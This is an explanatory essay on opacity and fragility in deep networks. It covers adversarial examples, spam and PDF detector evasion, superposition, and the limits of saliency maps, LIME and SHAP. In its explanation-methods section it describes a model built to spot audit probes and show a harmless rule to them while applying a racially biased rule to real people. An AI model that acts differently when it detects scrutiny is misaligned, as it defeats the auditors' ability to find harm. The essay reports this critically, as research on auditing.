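# Opacity and fragility in deep learning: adversarial examples and the limits of technical fixes

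## How a deep network learns, and where the two weaknesses come from

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current systems that recognise images, transcribe speech or produce text. It produces deep networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. The numbers these units use are set by training on examples, not by a programmer. Deep learning has had two weaknesses since it became the dominant method for image recognition in the early 2010s. The first is opacity, meaning that people often cannot tell why a network gave a particular output. The second is fragility, which many writers call brittleness, meaning that a network can fail on inputs a person would find easy. Engineers have spent more than a decade trying to fix both, but some critics of the technology argue that even successful fixes would leave much of its harm in place.

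### From pixels to class scores

Classifying handwritten digits is the standard small exercise in deep learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained several classifiers on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. In one of them, the input is a picture of 784 pixels, each represented by a number between 0 and 1. The first layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel value by a number specific to that unit and pixel, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The 100 results go to a second layer of 100 units, which process them in the same way. A last layer of ten units converts the second layer's results into ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

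The multipliers and constants are the network's weights. This network has 89,610 of them (78,400 multipliers in the first layer, 10,000 in the second, 1,000 in the last, and 210 constants). With different weights, the same layers can sort shoes instead of digits. Today's large language models are deep networks too, with a different arrangement of layers and billions of weights.

### Training by small steps

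Nobody can follow 89,610 numbers by hand, but two pixels and three units are enough to show the process. Let x₁ be the brightness of a left pixel and x₂ that of a right pixel, and suppose the network should give a score near 1 when the left one is brighter and near 0 when it is darker. The squeezing function is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Partway through training the network might look like this:

a₁ = s(2x₁ − 2x₂)

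a₂ = s(−2x₁ + 2x₂)

score = s(3a₁ − 3a₂)

For a picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the first unit receives a total of 1 and outputs 0.73. The second receives −1 and outputs 0.27. The last unit receives 1.39 and outputs the score, 0.80. The right answer is 1, so the score is 0.20 too low.

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. Here the loss is 0.22. It would be zero for a score of 1, and it grows without limit as the score approaches zero.

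Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. For example, raising the weight of 3 that multiplies a₁ raises the last unit's total at a rate of 0.73, the value of a₁. Raising that total lowers the loss at a rate of 0.2, the gap between the score and the right answer. The loss therefore falls at a rate of 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.146, as the weight grows. Backpropagation repeats this multiplication backwards, layer by layer, to find the rate for every weight in the network. Together the rates make up the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Raising only the example weight, from 3 to 3.146, increases the score to 0.82 and reduces the loss to 0.20. Real training starts from random weights, changes them all at once, and repeats the step over many examples.

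The backward calculation need not stop at the weights. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that they posted openly in 2017, carry it through to the inputs for a network of just this shape. With vₖᵢ for the weight from pixel i to unit k, and wₖ for the weight from unit k to the output, the score changes with pixel i at the rate

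score × (1 − score) × Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ)vₖᵢ.

To find the rate at which the score changes with a pixel, one multiplies the sensitivities along each path from that pixel to the score, then adds the products. For the picture above, the rate is 0.38 for the left pixel and −0.38 for the right. Darkening the left pixel by 0.1 and brightening the right by the same amount lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.71. Anyone who has the weights can therefore use the same arithmetic to improve the network on a picture or to alter the picture so that the network does worse. The second use led to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model errs while a person still sees the original content.

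### What a test score covers

Developers keep some examples out of training to use as test data. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. The digit network of Szegedy and colleagues misclassified none of its training pictures and 1.64% of its test pictures, for a clean accuracy of about 98.4%. That is an achievement because the test pictures were not used to set the weights.

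But the test digits come from the same collection as the training digits. The 98.4% is an average over pictures of that kind, so it is a good forecast for similar pictures but no guarantee for others. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible 784-pixel pictures is 1,889 digits long, and MNIST has 60,000 for training. The network returns ten scores for every possible picture, including television static, but training lowers the loss only on the examples. Biggio and colleagues point out that where training data are scarce, little constrains the function's value. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) similarly describes models as working very well, but only on a very small part of the inputs they might encounter.

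Nearly all possible pictures are static that nobody will ever submit, so their number matters far less than whether failures lie close to ordinary pictures. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by first adding random noise to the training digits. With a typical change of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the digit network still made no errors. With noise ten times as strong, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified about half of a sample correctly. The researchers then used the network itself to compute a change for each picture. A typical change of 0.058 per pixel, little more than half the size of the harmless noise, reduced accuracy to zero. The failures therefore lie very close to the training examples, in directions that random sampling almost never hits. A bigger test set from the same source would not have revealed them, even with random noise added.

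### Two claims, not one

A reader can see from the two-pixel network's weights that the score exceeds one half exactly when the left pixel is brighter, but nobody can work out the digit network's rule by inspecting its weights. Its makers chose the layers, the loss and the examples, and the training procedure set the weights. Nobody wrote down what distinguishes a 4 from a 9, so there is no specification to consult when the network gets one wrong. Szegedy and colleagues attribute the difficulty of interpreting such networks to the fact that their computation is "automatically discovered by backpropagation".

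A system is opaque when people cannot tell why it gave the output it gave. A company can cause this by keeping the system's weights secret, but publishing them does not fix it. Someone with all 89,610 weights can repeat every multiplication behind an answer and still be unable to explain it in terms a handwriting teacher would recognise as a reason.

Fragility is the tendency to fail on inputs that a person would find easy. Because the standard is human performance, a network can be highly accurate on unaltered inputs and still be fragile. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a toy turtle that MIT undergraduates 3D-printed in 2018. Google's image-recognition service labelled it a rifle from one viewpoint after another. The students had designed the turtle's surface to cause this error, but fragility also includes failures on unusual inputs that nobody designed.

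Opacity concerns what people can find out about a system, while fragility concerns what the system does, so evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other. Writers often treat them as a single trait, as the same magazine article does when it describes systems that "work opaquely and sometimes make elementary mistakes". A connection is plausible, because if nobody can read the rule a system follows, nobody can list in advance the cases where it will go wrong. But the connection still needs an argument, and some of the evidence points the other way. Hava Siegelmann, who started a research programme on deception of AI for the US defence research agency DARPA, told the magazine that explainable AI is "the easiest thing to trick", since its makers train it to produce whatever will convince people. Older and more solid evidence comes from spam.

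### From spam filters to deep networks

Many accounts date the study of such attacks to 2014. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this a misconception and date it to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game. Standard methods assumed that the data would not change in response to the classifier, but spammers changed their messages to evade filters. They broke up suspicious words with punctuation, inserted innocent ones, and switched tricks when the filters caught up. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the easiest set of changes that would get a given message past a given filter, and then designed a filter that anticipates those changes.

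A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* showed that a classifier can be readable and still fragile. They trained two common types of filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter adds up the weights of the words and other features in a message and blocks it if the sum exceeds a threshold. This is about as readable as a classifier gets, because anyone with the list of weights can look up what each word contributes. Yet an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, and an attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms, but it also had larger weights for an attacker to exploit. A single feature could supply 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through.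 Attackers who had to guess still found the less accurate filter somewhat easier to beat.

Such filters are linear, meaning that each feature raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount whatever else the message contains. Around 2010, hope was growing that non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, would hold up better against attacks. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of their samples got past it. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's complicated internal transformation was protecting it, which amounts to a theory of safety through opacity. The theory failed within the year. Their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and an attack that followed the gradient of the non-linear function did much better. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack themselves to evade non-linear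 PDF detectors.

Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, had built that gradient attack. They tested it on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, allowing the attacker to add keywords to a file but not remove them, because removal tends to break the file. A linear detector missed nearly all the malicious files after five to ten additions, mostly of the keyword with the highest weight. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because the function they computed was so flat around many malicious files that the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the attack also moved files towards regions where harmless files are common, it evaded the networks far more often. The attack worked almost as well without the detector's weights, using a copy trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

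Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in the same year while trying to understand what deep networks learn, and their paper reports both weaknesses. To study opacity, they examined the common practice of interpreting a unit by finding the pictures that excite it most. Such pictures do share visible traits, such as a diagonal stroke, but pictures that excite a random mixture of units share traits just as clearly. This undermines the idea that each unit stands for something in particular. To study fragility, they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected to see the background or the structure of the object change, but found differences that the eye could barely detect. Linear classifiers failed the same test after changes of similar size, so the failure does not require depth. Work on the subject then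 grew quickly, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their survey.

Social critics of AI later took up both findings. In the 2022 book *Resisting AI*, McQuillan cites unexpected failures and the lack of explainability as reasons to question the technology altogether. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) describes AI as an arrangement of institutions and ideologies as well as technologies. On that description, an engineer can retrain a network without changing the institution that runs it. Which harms would remain if anyone could find out why a network gave its output, and no input that a person finds easy made it fail?

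## What it means to call a deep network opaque

People may be unable to find out why a network gave its output for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. The first is secrecy, where a company or government withholds the system. The second is a lack of technical literacy, where the system is open but the people examining it cannot read code or mathematics. The third remains even when people have both access and technical skill, because training a network adjusts thousands of numbers at once to lower a loss, and nothing in that procedure makes the result resemble the steps of human reasoning.

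A refused loan can involve all of these forms of opacity. Suppose a bank turns down a customer because a network gave her a low score. The bank treats the network as a trade secret, the customer has studied no mathematics beyond school, and the bank's own engineers do not know why the score was low. A court could order the bank to hand over the network, and an expert witness could examine it on the customer's behalf, but the expert would not know why the score was low either.

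In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel studies the opacity that troubles skilled makers and users, setting aside opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy. One example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where software keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Physicists there considered using deep networks for this sorting. Some called the change "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another, even though the physicists knew the mathematics and nothing was hidden from them.

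### What publishing the weights achieves

If the makers of the digit network published all its weights, the network would no longer be secret, but little else would change. A reader working by hand, at ten seconds per multiplication, would need about 248 hours, or six working weeks, to get the ten scores for one picture, which a computer could calculate in a fraction of a second.

The published list is also one of many that would produce the same scores. Swapping two units in the first layer, along with every weight attached to them, moves 1,770 numbers to new places in the list. The scores for every picture stay the same, so a number's position in the list means nothing by itself.

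Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it.

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether and why the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque to the person if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of these elements. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and so is what counts as relevant. For example, one mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

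Whether the digit network is opaque under this definition depends largely on which elements count as "relevant". If they are the multiplications, six weeks of arithmetic make one answer transparent. If they include whatever distinguishes a 4 from a 9, doing the arithmetic does not reveal them. Requiring knowledge of "all" relevant elements is also very strict, since few people know every relevant element of anything complicated. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits ordinary usage better.

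Creel disputes Humphreys's suggestion, made in a 2004 book, that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel argues that even the simplest calculation runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can read the code and logs afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle than speed. Working through a network with a billion weights, each used once, would take a person about 317 years without a break at ten seconds per multiplication. Even a reader who finished would not know how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributed.

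Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. People can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, for example, implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages and, by comparing the results, uncovered coding errors that the field had not noticed. They had known the algorithm but not everything the code was doing. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data, and reading the algorithm or the code will not reveal the corruption.

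Some of the disagreement about whether deep networks are opaque comes from confusing two algorithms. Engineers wrote the training algorithm and understand it, but they don't have the same understanding of the algorithm that training produces in the weights. Creel accepts that someone with the weights and the input can trace how a smaller network responds, and in that sense can know how the code works. But that person still lacks functional transparency, because the trace does not show why the network classified the picture correctly or why another network, trained the same way, might divide the pictures differently.

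Publishing the weights also leaves out facts that are easy to state. Some courts use risk scores that rely on a defendant's earlier arrests. Where the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence, the scores are skewed too. As Creel points out, nobody can detect this from the algorithm or the code. One has to know how the data were collected. In *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) add more sources to the list and argue that the best route to transparency depends on the case.

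### Three features in two units

Researchers could recover the learned algorithm by working out what each unit responds to if every unit responded to just one feature of the input, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a network. Some units in real image networks do behave like this, but they seem to be rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things.

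Mixed units have two explanations, one of which is fairly harmless. In the harmless case, a network records a feature as a pattern across several units, which researchers call a distributed representation. Suppose two units record whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. French adds 0.71 to both units. A dog subtracts 0.71 from the first and adds 0.71 to the second. Each unit now responds to both features, so neither has a single meaning. But the two patterns are at right angles, so no information is lost. Adding the two units and multiplying by 0.71 gives the value of the French feature, and subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 0.71 gives the value of the dog feature. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar rotation to show that mixed units alone do not prove that features are competing for space.

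They do compete in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has units. Add a third feature, whether the text contains a date, and keep two units. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the best arrangement spreads them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

dog = (−0.5, 0.87)

date = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products. A text in French with no dog and no date sets the units to (1, 0). The reading for French is correctly 1. The readings for dog and date are both −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although neither is present. If the layer replaces negative readings with zero, as units in many networks do, the false readings disappear.

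| Features present | Values of the two units | Readings (French, dog, date) | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French, dog and date | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two units store the features perfectly as long as only one appears at a time. When two appear together, each is recovered at half strength. When all three appear at equal strength, both units are at zero, as they are for a text with none of the features, so no later layer can distinguish the two texts.

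Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in one text in twenty, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of texts, but this rises to 50% if each is present in half of texts. Elhage and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained small networks to pass five artificial features of unequal importance through two units. When features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

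Larger layers get better terms. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the worst overlap between any two of d features, stored as directions of equal length in m units:

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For three features in two units, the limit is 0.5, so no arrangement beats the one above. For 1,000 features in 100 units, it falls to about 0.095. A real arrangement may do worse than the limit, but there is room to store many features with little interference.

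This makes the network hard to interpret. The first unit in the example has a value of −0.5 for both a dog and a date, so that unit alone cannot show which one the text contains. Researchers have to look for directions instead, and the weights do not identify them. The toy case is easy only because its author chose the features. In a trained network the features are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, and researchers have to estimate them with explanation methods that have problems of their own.

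Researchers can also miss a feature that a network does represent. Shi and colleagues analyze an example in which a single unit stores two rare features, one as +1 and the other as −1. A readout that cuts off at zero recovers both features unless they occur together. The best linear readout, a common test for a feature, never accounts for more than half of the variation in either, however rare they are.

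The geometry of superposition is better established than how far it explains the opacity of large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what their results from toy models imply for real networks. They suspected, though, that real networks behave like noisy copies of much larger ones, and that the interference might contribute to adversarial examples. A network can also be opaque without superposition.

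### Four hard cases

A decision tree has no superposition. It sorts each case by a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. But a tree that asks twenty questions per case can have 1,048,576 endpoints. In 2016 Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, proposed calling a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person can trace one path through this tree in about a minute, but reading every path at that pace would take more than eight working years. So the tree is transparent to an applicant who wants to know which answers led to her refusal, but opaque to an inspector who wants to know how it treats applicants in general. Creel makes the same distinction when she objects that one traceable path cannot make a whole program transparent. If it could, a program would count as transparent even when the only path anyone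 could follow led straight to an error message.

A linear model with thousands of inputs, such as the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, can make decisions that are hard to explain in words even though its rule is known. The rule fits on one line, and anyone can say exactly what would happen if one input changed, whereas in a deep network the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the picture. But if 5,000 inputs each push the score slightly up or down, and it ends just above the threshold, there may be no shorter explanation than the sum of all 5,000 terms. Deep networks also have many inputs to account for, and their rule is unknown.

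Human judgement can also be opaque by Humphreys's definition, both to the person making it and to everyone else. An experienced doctor may look at a patient and judge that a standard treatment will not suit him, without being able to state the rule she used. Other doctors cannot inspect her thinking, and any reason she gives afterwards may not be what led her to that judgement. A network is in some ways easier to study, since researchers can run it on a million cases, change one input at a time and repeat the experiment.

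Trpin (2022), in *Research Artificial Intelligence and Standards of Transparency*, concludes that AI used in research should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. There is a decent case for a difference in standards. A doctor's colleagues can question her, share much of her training, and know roughly what mistakes a tired or overconfident doctor makes. Knowing how people err is less help with networks, which can fail on inputs that no person would find hard. A doctor can also be held to account by losing her licence, which is not possible for a network.

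The last case is a drug that works for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. Few patients object to taking such drugs, even though the process between the pill and the effect is as opaque as anything in a deep network.

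### Whether opacity is objectionable in itself

Opacity can hide errors, and some critics also make the stronger claim that an opaque decision can wrong a person even when it is correct. They argue that people are entitled to dispute decisions that seriously affect them, and that to do so a person needs to know what the decision was based on. Without that knowledge, she can say that the result is wrong but cannot point to a mistake. If nobody can tell her, she has lost something she was entitled to, however accurate the system is. In court this is a matter of due process, because a defendant who cannot examine the grounds for a risk score cannot challenge it.

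Opacity also makes it hard to assign responsibility. An official who signs a decision normally answers for the reasons behind it. If she relies on a score she cannot assess, it seems harsh to blame her for a mistake she could not have caught, yet the engineers did not make the decision. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, foresee this problem in medicine. Once AI systems become more accurate than doctors, they argue, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to follow the systems' verdicts, even though the systems will often be black boxes. A doctor can then tell her patient the verdict but can say little about what in his case led to it. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, examine a longer list of such arguments, which appeal to autonomy,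 informed consent, trust and law.

The philosopher Alex John London has countered that in medicine, tested reliability can matter more than explanation. He says the demand for explanation is modeled on fields like structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes almost completely. He argues that medicine lacks such complete knowledge. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there, although each had a theory behind it.

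Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. On this view, trust should depend on careful testing. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice", because a doctor who follows it will miss diagnoses for the sake of an explanation that may be worthless.

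*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this position as an argument from consistency, which holds that if medicine accepts drugs on the evidence of trials, it should accept machine-learning models on the same evidence. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defends a general version for algorithms, which he calls computational reliabilism. It is a form of externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts its holder cannot inspect, such as the reliability of the method that produced it.

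London wants regulators to approve a system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. The system would first have to go through trials against standard care and tests on data from different settings. Regulators would discourage other uses and keep checking accuracy after the system goes into service. A developer who reports only clean accuracy on a held-back part of the same dataset would not meet these requirements.

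But the comparison with drugs has weak points. A doctor who prescribes lithium can usually tell the patient that he is getting it because he has a certain disorder and trials have shown that lithium helps people who have it. Only the way the drug produces its effect is unexplained. When a network supplies the diagnosis, the unexplained step comes earlier, in the judgement about this particular patient. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, also objects to London's use of lithium, on the basis of the ethical care that physicians owe their patients.

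In a well-known pneumonia study, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths better than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care was keeping them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London rightly replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. But test records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so the network could have passed an accuracy test and still led hospitals to send asthmatic patients home. Either a readable model or a trial of the new use might have exposed the danger, and the readable model would have done so before anyone was at risk.

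London's argument also depends on observable outcomes. Doctors can often see them, such as when a biopsy result comes back or a patient recovers, but courts see fewer. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody learns whether he would have offended if released, so his case can't be used to measure how reliable the score is.

Even a good measurement of accuracy covers many decisions and doesn't show whether a particular one was right. Suppose trials show that a system reads 95 scans in 100 correctly, while doctors manage 90. That is an excellent reason for a hospital to use it. A patient who thinks her scan is among the five misread can't check this from the figure, but she can ask for a biopsy, and if she gets one she hardly needs the network's reasons. The detained defendant has no such test. His only way out of jail is to challenge the grounds for his score, and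 he can't do that unless someone can tell him what they were.

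## Explanation methods and what they establish

Researchers have tried three ways to give people like the detained defendant the grounds for a decision. They can keep the network and compute an explanation of each output afterwards, replace the network with a model simple enough to read, or study the network's internal mechanisms to understand how it works. A law can require a bank to explain a refusal, but the explanation may still be false. It therefore matters what each method establishes, especially whether it would have warned anyone of a failure in advance and whether the person affected could use it.

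### Heat maps over pictures

A saliency map colours each pixel of a picture according to how much it mattered to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. For the two-pixel network's picture, with a left pixel of 0.8 and a right pixel of 0.3, the gradient was 0.38 for the left pixel and −0.38 for the right, and the map shows those two numbers as colours.

The gradient only gives the effect of a slight change, but someone who asks why the score was 0.80 usually wants to know more than that. A popular alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a blank picture and moves in small steps to the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel's value. These products add up to the difference between the two pictures' scores.

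For the two-pixel network, the explanation depends on which blank picture is used as the starting point. A black picture and a white picture both score 0.50, so in either case the pixels' contributions add up to a rise of 0.30. Starting from black, the bright left pixel gets +0.48 and the dark right pixel gets −0.18, so the left pixel seems to be responsible. Starting from white, the left pixel gets −0.12 and the right gets +0.42, so the right pixel gets the credit and the left counts against the answer. Neither account is truer than the other, because the network only compares the two pixels.

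In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. Besides integrated gradients, they examined guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it works back through the layers, and GradCAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer and highlights broad regions. Researchers had often relied on visual appeal when designing these methods.

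One test used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block from the output layer down, and redrew the maps after each block. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed a great deal. The guided backpropagation maps barely changed, even after all the learned weights had been replaced. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was lost almost immediately.

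In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. If an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

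Several methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. This is partly why the shape of a digit on a black background still shows through when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation.

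*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passes them when each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label, so the 2018 result doesn't show that the method is useless everywhere. Passing doesn't show that a map is right either, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. For real photographs, nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

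A heat map can help an engineer spot some failures. If the map of a chest X-ray is brightest over a printed label in the corner, she has good reason to worry. But she can only map pictures she has, so the method is little help with unusual pictures that nobody has collected. A patient who sees the map of her own scan learns where the network was sensitive, but not which features of that patch of lung counted as disease. Someone can also alter a picture to change the map at will without changing the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a statistical critique of the field, takes this as a sign that the output never determined the map.

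### A simple stand-in for one decision

Banks and courts mostly deal with tables of facts about people, and the best-known explanation methods for these are LIME and SHAP. Both need only the ability to send inputs to a model and see what comes back. To explain one refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, gets the model's answer for each, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. Formally, with f for the real model, g for the stand-in and x′ for an altered copy, LIME looks for the g that minimises

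Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g),

where π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the applicant and Ω(g) counts the features the stand-in uses.

SHAP has the same structure but takes its weighting from game theory, so that the contributions add up exactly. Suppose a model gives an applicant a default risk of 0.8, against an average of 0.5 in a reference group. SHAP divides the extra 0.3 between her income and her debts. With her own income and the reference group's debts, the model returns 0.7. With her own debts and the reference group's income, it returns 0.4. Her income therefore adds 0.2 if SHAP puts it in first and 0.4 if second, an average of 0.3. Her debts subtract 0.1 if SHAP puts them in first and add 0.1 if second, an average of zero.

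In SHAP's explanation, the loan applicant's income accounts for everything and her debts for nothing. She might conclude that there is no point in paying off her debts, but if they matched the reference group's, her predicted risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.7, which could be enough to get her the loan. SHAP's attribution is correct, but it doesn't show her whether reducing her debts would help.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest operator can control the explanations these methods produce. Both methods test a model on altered copies of a record. The copies are often unlike any real person, because LIME adds random noise to every feature and SHAP mixes features from different records. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the copies from real records, then built a model that applies a biased rule to real records and a harmless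 one to suspected copies. Real people get the biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule.

One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial system. The biased rule classed every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. In one defendant's explanation before the attack, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature a weight of zero. After the attack, it gave race a weight of zero and gave 0.42 to a meaningless feature that the researchers had added. The table shows the results on all three datasets when the harmless rule used a single feature.

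| Dataset | Hidden basis of the decisions | LIME explanations misled | SHAP explanations misled | Decisions unchanged by the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The model built to hide the bias from LIME still made the same decisions as the biased rule on every test record. The attack worked less well against SHAP. When the harmless rule used two features instead of one, the attack moved race out of first place in only 67% of the COMPAS explanations. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) tries to counter the attack.

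An auditor could also have caught this fraud without any explanation method. Counting the decisions on real records by race would have shown that every African American defendant received one decision and everyone else received the other. Honest operators face a related problem because LIME and SHAP explain a decision about a real person partly from the model's outputs for invented people, and the model may treat the two differently even if no one designed it to.

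Careful use of these methods could have exposed at least one failure already described. In the pneumonia study, LIME might well have listed asthma as a factor that lowered an asthmatic patient's risk of death, and a doctor would have seen at once that something was wrong. But someone would have had to run LIME on an asthmatic patient's case. A short list of factors is also easier for a layperson to use than a heat map. But if a customer disputes a factor on the list, the bank can answer, perhaps correctly, that the list describes the stand-in model and that the real model works differently.

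### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad habits and could do great harm, and that developers should build models that are interpretable to begin with. A simple explanation that agreed with the network on every input could replace the network. If the explanation disagrees on some inputs, the person relying on it may be one of the exceptions, and usually nobody can tell her whether she is. That risk may be tolerable when choosing which advertisement to show, but not when deciding whether someone goes to jail.

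The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. It traces this habit to the field's origins in low-stakes work such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. This is a good reason to make developers show that they tried, but it doesn't prove that a readable model will always match a network's accuracy. Caruana's team gave up some accuracy to make their model readable.

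Rudin's argument is stronger for tabular data, because each column already means something to the people involved. Suppose a risk score adds two points for each earlier arrest, and the form lists three arrests for a defendant who has had one. The defendant can find the error, prove it and demand a new score. An inspector can also read the whole rule before anyone uses it.

A readable model can still be fooled or biased. Lowd and Meek's spam filters were readable, but attackers got past them with a list of ordinary words. As Slack and colleagues note, legal scholars and computer scientists have shown that even a completely transparent model can discriminate in ways that are hard to detect, because one variable can stand in for another. For example, a rule that uses postcodes but not race may still sort people largely by race.

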